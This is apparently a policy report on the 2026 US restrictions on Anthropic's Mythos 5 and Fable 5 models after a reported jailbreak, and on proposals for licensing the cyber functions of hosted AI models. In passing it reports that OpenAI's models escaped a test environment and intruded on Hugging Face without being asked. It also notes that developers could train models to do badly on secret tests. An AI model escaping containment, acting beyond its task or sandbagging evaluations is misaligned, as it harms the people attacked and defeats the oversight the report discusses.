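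If those results are right, a foreign intelligence service could have done the same work without Anthropic, so the restriction denied it very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. A jailbreak that unlocks a harmless task may also be a first step towards one that unlocks something dangerous. Anthropic replies that the American and British governments and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the government did not publish its evidence.

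Some people suspected that the June restriction was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company insisted on limits to the military's use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the restriction as further proof that he had been right to drop the company. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that Sacks denied any connection. A government with published criteria could answer this suspicion by showing that it would have treated another company the same way.

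### The approved list

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He attached a list of organisations that, along with their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and he allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter but gives no criteria for joining or staying on the list.

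Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned before Fable 5. This makes sense if the government trusted a few known organisations more than it trusted safeguards meant to work for everyone. An organisation on the list could decide which of its staff used the model, much as an NRC licensee decides who can handle a radioactive source. But the NRC's rules set out how a company can apply for a licence.

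Miller reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. These promises resemble licence conditions, although Anthropic no longer needed a licence.

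Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. If Anthropic was right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, its users gained little safety from the filter.

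The government continued to influence the list after the legal requirement ended. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to restore access to Mythos 5 for the other members of Glasswing, including those abroad.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing members | The public | Not released |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all customers | Withdrawn from all customers | Not released |
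| 26 June | Organisations on the government's list | Still withdrawn | A small group of partners |
| 1 July | US organisations, with wider access under discussion | The public | A small group of partners |

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI received no such letter, but it also changed its plans. It had intended to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and showed the model to the government beforehand. Officials asked it to start with a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with the government. The Trump administration had approved those partners, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

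OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" when he announced it. Earlier that month he had said that the executive order "gets the balance right", so he seems to have supported the review but disliked its first result. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step while it helped to design a repeatable process, and Axios reported that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. In April OpenAI had said that it did not want to decide centrally who could defend themselves. If officials approved the customers, the government would make that decision instead of OpenAI, but it would still be centralized.

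On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, although the executive order did not require OpenAI to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that Anthropic's treatment was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's behaviour fits that explanation, but a company that took the security concern seriously might also have agreed to the same request. A case in which a developer refused would be a better test, but none is known.

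### What 18 days can show

The licence requirement lasted 18 days. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where goods pass through a physical chokepoint. This is a good objection to controls on downloaded weights, but a hosted model has a chokepoint, because every request goes to computers that the provider or its cloud partners control.

The episode cannot show whether the restriction prevented any attacks. If misuse of the two models would have caused one serious attack a year on average, the chance of no attack in any given 18 days would be about 95 per cent even without the restriction. Attackers could also keep using other companies' models, and anyone who had already used Fable 5 to find a flaw still knew about it.

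The harms are also uncertain. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the restriction hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner similarly said that allies were supposed to be using the models for defence at that moment. Neither quantified the damage, and defenders could still use Anthropic's older models. Anthropic could estimate part of the harm by comparing how many flaws Glasswing members found in the weeks before, during and after the suspension.

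The restriction may also have discouraged companies from reporting weaknesses. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies will be less open about vulnerabilities if disclosing them leads to a recall. Nobody could detect this effect after a single case, but a fall in the number of jailbreaks that companies report to the government would be an early sign.

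### An unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In late July, it was still unclear how reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether companies could really decline, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House did not publish it.

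The document was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the document covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI testing institute had examined both companies' models before release.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. The largest companies can plan their releases around the rules, but a small developer that has never seen them cannot prepare. Stigler would have expected such a rule to favour established firms, which could happen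 even if officials did not intend it.

Leaving out open-source developers is also odd from a security point of view. Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, so the government has the most to gain from reviewing open-source models before release.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold. The NRC withholds its guidance on screening applicants for a similar reason, but it publishes which materials need a licence, what applicants must submit and how they can contest a refusal. The White House could likewise publish the framework's procedures and deadlines without revealing the test questions.

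### How a voluntary scheme can become binding

Tillipman, who studies government contracts, argues that even if no law requires developers to take part in the review, the federal government can use its purchases to make it compulsory in practice.

Suppose an agency wants software to process benefit claims, and offers extra points to bidders whose AI model has been through the government's review. A contractor that builds its software on another company's model then has a reason to choose a reviewed one. Even a developer that has never sold anything to the government has to take part in the review or risk losing the contractor's business. If most bidders use reviewed models, the agency can make review a minimum requirement. Agencies have a strong motive to do this, because few could test a model's cyber capabilities themselves, and none wants to have chosen a model that causes a disaster.

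The government can impose such purchasing requirements in three ways. Congress can pass a law, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many private buyers then asked for the same features. The president can change the general rules for federal purchases. Or an agency can add a condition to its contracts, which attracts the least attention. The Energy Department has already done something similar with the administration's rules against political bias in AI, which bind subcontractors at every level.

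Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the programme under which the government approves cloud computing services. It began as guidance to agencies and became, in practice, a condition of selling to them. Congress later wrote it into law. In another case, the Pentagon turned a policy on protecting sensitive information into cybersecurity requirements for its contractors, though industry narrowed them and delayed them for years. These examples show that voluntary schemes can become requirements, but not how often they do, because nobody would cite a scheme that faded away as a precedent.

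Procurement gives the government less influence over a developer if neither the developer nor its customers want federal business. It would also do little to control a foreign developer that publishes its model weights. But the largest American developers all want government business. A company that lost a contract could challenge the terms it had been able to read, but probably not the classified test behind them.

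### The case for a limited power

Critics from different political camps say the result is in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it that way on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The June licence rested on a disputed reading of a statute, and the voluntary framework has no statute of its own, so neither clearly meets Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit. Developers therefore face some of the burdens of a permit system without its usual protections.

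The lack of protections matters most when officials choose the trusted partners. An analyst at the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, warned that officials could use the selection to punish companies that had quarrelled with the administration. The Center for American Progress, which is usually on the other side of politics, imagines an administration giving one party's national committee a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Neither claims that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out because the list and the criteria are secret.

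Many of the critics still want the government to be able to restrict a dangerous model. Amodei had called for this power two days before the letter arrived, along with compulsory testing by independent experts and protection against political favouritism. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic might gain from strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but it made this argument while losing access to its own best models.

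The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the decision was disclosed, courts could review it and Congress could overturn it. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that remedies should be proportionate to the problem. In June, for example, officials might have given Anthropic a week to block the reported technique before closing access to the whole model. A week would have been too long if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, so the government would also need a quick way to judge severity. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find.

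Tillipman would have CAISI publish the standard and accredit independent testers, while the NSA would supply secret details of the threats. Developers could then see what the government expected of them, and no single agency would have early access to every new model.

Members of Congress have introduced at least two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The Remote Access Security Act has gone further and passed the House. It would settle whether the Commerce Department can control the use of a hosted model from abroad, but Congress would still have to decide when officials may use that power and how a developer can challenge their decisions.

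## Whether the lessons apply to AI models

A law could require permission to train an AI model, to release it, to rent the computing power it needs, or to use it. The restrictions of June 2026 limited who could use two finished models, but most earlier proposals targeted the companies that make AI models.

### Four places to require permission

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed licences for developers of the most capable models. A developer might need one licence to release a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug, and perhaps another to develop it. They suggested the second licence because thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company may use a model internally long before selling it. They compared this with the select agent rules, under which a laboratory needs permission even if its bacteria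 never leave the building. They did not think the models of 2023 were dangerous enough to justify licensing. They also warned that early rules might become hard to change and might strengthen established companies.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) lists several backers of AI licensing, including Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would need a licence, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. It also sets out a detailed scheme in which a regulator would approve models before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing approval gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and might later need its approval to start a run and to release the resulting model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a system with three licences might work. Microsoft would need one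 for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose extending know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing power. When they wrote, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their most advanced chips. The checks would apply above a threshold measured in total calculations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours on its bills. The company would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. It could also cut a customer off at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip after exporting it. But a customer could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several cloud companies, unless those companies shared information.

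Toh and Jain's three tiers, by contrast, apply to a model's users. The table shows where each kind of proposal would require permission.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Who checks | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers | Making a powerful model | A regulator | Training it in another country |
| Approval before release | Offering a particular model to others | A regulator | Using the model only inside the company |
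| KYC checks on computing power | Renting enough chips to make one | The cloud company | Splitting the work or owning the chips |
| Tiered user access | Using the model's more dangerous functions | The provider or a public body | Downloading a similar model |

### Copies that nobody can recall

Inspectors can count and collect radioactive sources but not copies of published model weights. Toh and Jain also point out that a regulator tests one version of a model, and once the weights are public, other people can alter it, combine it with other software and pass it on. The regulator's approval then provides little information about the versions in use.

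Like model weights, bacteria and genetic data are easy to copy. The select agent rules therefore restrict access to the bacteria, and UK Biobank keeps its data on its own platform, where it can log use and close accounts immediately. A company that hosts a model can do the same, so the rules for data platforms transfer well to hosted models. The rules for radioactive sources transfer poorly to published weights, because anyone who has the weights can copy them.

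Hosting only helps if the weights stay secret, because a thief who copies them avoids every check on customers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. If a government licensed developers at all, security against theft would be a sensible first condition.

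### A lead of a few months

A refused applicant might be able to get a comparable open model within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its measure, which combines results from many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For computer security alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) gave a lag of six to seven months in October.

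The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

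A lag of four to seven months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April would end between early August and early November. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

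American licensing would have limited effect on these models, because Chinese companies make them. Even an American developer could avoid some controls by publishing its model, because US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain without restriction (LawAI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open-source models.

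Delaying attackers' access can still be worthwhile. If defenders get a capable model six months before attackers do, they can use the time to find and repair many flaws. Approval speed therefore matters when judging a licensing system, because any wait for approval shortens the defenders' lead. A two-month wait would remove a third of a six-month lead. By contrast, a radioactive source is as dangerous next year as it is today, so the well-logging company's wait costs it money but does not weaken the licence's protection.

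Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion by OpenAI's models. A rule that suppressed open models would take that option away from defenders who had been refused by a closed provider.

### No short list of dangerous uses

The select agent programme can publish a list of organisms, and the NRC can rank radioactive sources by the injuries they would cause. No one could classify a general AI model this way, because the same model drafts letters, writes software and finds security flaws. A licence for the whole model would require people who use it only for harmless work, such as writing novels, to apply for permission because others might use it for hacking.

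A provider can instead restrict particular functions. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, recommends developing ways to recognise requests that could help either group and answer them only for authorised users. Suppliers of synthetic DNA already similarly check what a sequence does and who ordered it.

Just as short DNA sequences are hard to screen, a dangerous project would be hard to recognise if a user divided it into requests that each looked innocent. A provider that keeps an account's history can look for a pattern across the requests, but not if the user spreads them over several companies. A stricter filter would catch more of these requests but also interrupt more ordinary programmers, as Anthropic found with the filter it added to Fable 5.

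### Thresholds that go out of date

Many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, because regulators can measure computing power before anyone knows what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly this measure became less useful. California's SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by doing more computing after each question instead of relying only on a larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

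The threshold is also hard to define. For example, if a training run failed and restarted from an earlier point, a regulator would have to decide whether to count the lost work. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them just under the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Spending is easier to measure, and a large developer stays covered when its methods change. Such a rule suits duties like protecting model weights from theft, but it doesn't determine which customers may use which functions.

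For that, a law could set the procedure and let an agency revise the details, as Congress did with the select agent list. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its computing threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, doubt that American agencies can follow their normal rule-making procedures fast enough to keep up with AI, and the NRC's abandoned rule on Category 3 sources supports their doubt. The provider of a hosted model can restrict a new function on the day it discovers the danger, so the regulator could let it act first and then decide within a few weeks whether the restriction should continue.

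### Agents that act without their user

Licensing is based on the assumption that the licence holder decides what to do with the technology. But an AI agent, a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, may do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Egan and Heim suggested in 2023 that cloud companies should confirm that each customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI model tried to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies. Such a check could catch an agent that opened its own account, but not one that misused the account of the company that deployed it.

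Toh and Jain rank systems on a five-step scale of autonomy, from those that only answer questions to those that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how they run. They would move systems near the top of the scale towards the strictest access tier, even if other measures of capability put them lower, because autonomy makes any mistake more harmful.

The rules for stockbrokers offer a more direct remedy. A provider can limit which computers an agent may contact and how many copies may run at once, just as a broker's credit limit caps a customer's orders. However, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. A limit on an agent therefore has to run on systems that the agent cannot change, and someone other than its designer should test it. An alert also has to stop the agent automatically, because employees may overlook it, as Knight Capital's staff did.

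### A licence for advanced cyber functions

These differences favour licensing some functions of hosted models over licensing whole models or published weights. Congress could create an independent authority to license computer security functions. LawAI thinks a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. A statute could also give applicants the protections that were missing in June 2026.

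Following Biber and Ruhl's reasoning about permits, the authority could divide the functions into three levels so that officials examine only the riskiest uses individually.

| Level | What the model may do | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Explain flaws and repair code that the user supplies | An ordinary account |
| Registered | Search for unknown flaws in software that the user maintains | Proof of identity and of responsibility for the software |
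| Licensed | Search other people's software for unknown flaws, or test an attack on a live system with its owner's consent | A licence from the authority |

The levels keep the work manageable. If 200,000 organisations and people applied, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of demand, and an official spent five hours on each application, the authority would need about 625 reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year. If only 5 per cent needed the licensed level, it would need about 31. The drawback is that independent researchers, who study other people's software, would face the full procedure even though they find flaws that the makers missed.

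**Identity.** For a ten-person company in Ohio that hospitals pay to test their defences, a private verification firm would check the identity of the owner and security lead. An official from the authority would check the company itself by visiting it and phoning a client on a number the official found independently. The second step is justified because, in the GAO's tests, a company without an office obtained a genuine licence from an examiner who had only talked to it. The visit takes time and is less informative than it would be for an applicant seeking a radioactive source, since many honest security testers work from home.

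The company would also name someone to decide which employees could use the licence and to report misuse, as registered laboratories do. Most case reports of failure concern people or organisations that already had permission. Naming a supervisor would do little in a one-person company, where that person would be supervising herself.

**Confirmation.** The licence would be an entry in the authority's register, which an AI company would check each time the customer signed in. The company could not accept a copy of the licence, because forged copies deceived sellers in the GAO's tests. If the register broke down, the company could rely on its last check for up to 24 hours, because a hospital under attack might otherwise lose its best tool. A withdrawn licence might therefore keep working for a day. The register would be a valuable target for hackers, because it would list the people with access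 to the most dangerous functions.

**Usage limits.** Before each test, the hospital would confirm its consent and list the systems that the company could attack. The AI company would block its network from connecting to anything else and cap the number of agents running at once. As under the market access rule, the customer could not raise the limits itself. Networks connect to suppliers and cloud services, so the list would sometimes block legitimate work until someone corrected it. The cap would also do little to stop a user who needed to find only one flaw.

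The AI company would keep logs of licensed use. An outside auditor would test its monitoring, because TD Bank saved money for years by leaving most transactions unmonitored. Because the logs would contain details of hospitals' weaknesses, they would need strong protection, and some clients might refuse to take part.

The company would have to renew its licence every year and report a new owner or security lead at once. A company might ignore its duty to report, as the clinic in Goiânia did when it moved, so the authority would also compare its register with company records every month. If each renewal took an hour, renewing 10,000 licences a year would take about six reviewers. An annual check would probably still miss an employee who had recently turned to crime, as the NRC's ten-year reinvestigations apparently did.

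If one authority handled all licensing, a company refused for fraud could not simply apply to another AI provider. Many American financial advisers who left FINRA's register kept a licence from another regulator, which shows the need for a single authority. But a wrongful refusal would do more harm under this system, because it would shut an honest company out of every provider's licensed functions at once. The authority could reduce this harm by separating refusals for suspected fraud from those for incomplete paperwork, and by deleting records of refusals after three years.

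**Deadlines.** The authority would have 30 days to decide. If open models are four to seven months behind, waiting that long would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' lead. If the authority missed the deadline, the applicant would get its fee back and could use the registered level in the meantime, but it would not get a licence automatically. Automatic approval after a missed deadline, as under the GENIUS Act, would be quicker for honest applicants, but a criminal could exploit it by applying when the authority was overloaded.

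**Appeals.** A company refused access would receive written reasons. It could ask an independent panel to reconsider within ten working days, and then go to court. British financial firms have similar rights, whereas OpenAI's applicants may never learn why they failed. One drawback is that a fraudster might learn from the reasons what to change. If the reasons would reveal a secret source, a lawyer with a security clearance could see them on the applicant's behalf, although this is slower and more expensive.

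The authority would also need to know whether its checks worked. Investigators could send it 30 fictitious applications a year, since a handful would give a poor estimate of its failure rate. It could also publish how many people applied, how many withdrew and how many waited too long.

Licensing would not stop someone from downloading an open model. Once a freely available model could perform a licensed function equally well, the licence would mainly burden people who obeyed the law. The authority could therefore ask CAISI to test new open models, and move a function to a lower level when an open model matched the licensed ones. The authority would have to act quickly, and in some months it might remove functions from the licensed level as fast as it added them.

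### Can licensing be enforced?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train models without a licence. Governments could look for them by watching data centres, but the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, for instance, training an image-recognition model to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. When GPT-4 was a leading model, they estimated that someone could train Falcon, then among the best open models, for under $1 million. They think licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most, and that governments would need extraordinary surveillance powers to enforce it for longer.

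The newest AI capabilities remain expensive even as older ones get cheaper. Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which only a handful of companies could afford. He also found the supply chain for AI more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. Many steps in making AI chips involve one to three companies, while each type of nuclear dual-use equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore monitor the leading developers without monitoring everyone. Belfield acknowledged that this argument would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites.

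The objection about secret training matters less for user licences, since the companies that host the most capable models are already known and the authority would not have to find hidden developers. But the authority would still have only months before similar open models appeared, less than the few years that Narayanan and Kapoor allowed.

They also object that licensing helps established companies. If only a few firms are allowed to build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one will affect every product that uses it. They saw the industry's lobbying for licences as an attempt to control its regulator. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, but a subsidy does not help a company that the regulator refuses to license.

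A licence for users would leave anyone free to build a model, but it could still favour large security firms over newcomers without lawyers or a list of satisfied clients. One partial solution, based on New York's conditional licence for cryptocurrency businesses, might be for a newcomer to work under an established licence holder for its first year, though this would make it dependent on a competitor.

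### The comparison with drug approval

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must run trials and show the results to the FDA. The drug is a fixed substance from a known manufacturer, and the trials measure what happens to patients. Carpenter (2024) gives several reasons why a simple version of this approach would suit advanced AI badly. The product is hard to define because a model changes with each update and works together with other software. Nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms. Risks may spread from one system to another, and several companies may share responsibility for building and running a system.

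Smith's separate licences for data centres, training and release partly address the last point, since each company would be responsible for its own stage. It also helps to ask a narrower question. AISI can measure how many steps of an attack a model completes on a simulated network, which is much easier than establishing that the model is safe in general. Carpenter himself thinks that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the difficulties. Even so, a model that cannot complete an attack in testing may succeed a month later with better tools. An approval would therefore need an expiry date or a duty to retest, and neither the regulator nor the public should treat it as proof of safety.

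### Free speech and fair procedure

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to license speech, and courts have not settled how far it protects software. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption method. According to Mark and Scher, the trial court accepted that his code was speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the machine instructions that people do not ordinarily read. The case is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think courts would probably treat model weights like object code and leave them unprotected, but protect the readable code that trains a model. They also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with an AI model as that person's speech.

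If the First Amendment applies, a licence requirement is a "prior restraint", because the government decides whether to allow speech before it happens. Courts can still accept one if it has clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The design above includes deadlines, written reasons and appeals partly to provide these safeguards. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic had no published standard for regaining access.

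A court might apply a much stricter test if the rule depended on what a model's answer was about. The government would then have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and was no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes succeed, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful training, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. But a rule that stopped a student from asking how a well-known attack worked would be hard to defend, particularly if the same explanation was in a textbook.

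A narrower licence would probably have a better chance in court. Breaking into a computer is an act, even if a model does it by writing text, and courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does rather than what it expresses. Congress could therefore leave explanations and published research alone and require a licence only when a model searches for new flaws or attacks a system. The requirement for searches would be harder to defend, because a search produces information that a researcher may want to publish. If a court struck it down, the authority could still require a licence for attacks on live systems, but a criminal could use a hosted model to find a flaw without a licence and then exploit it with other software.
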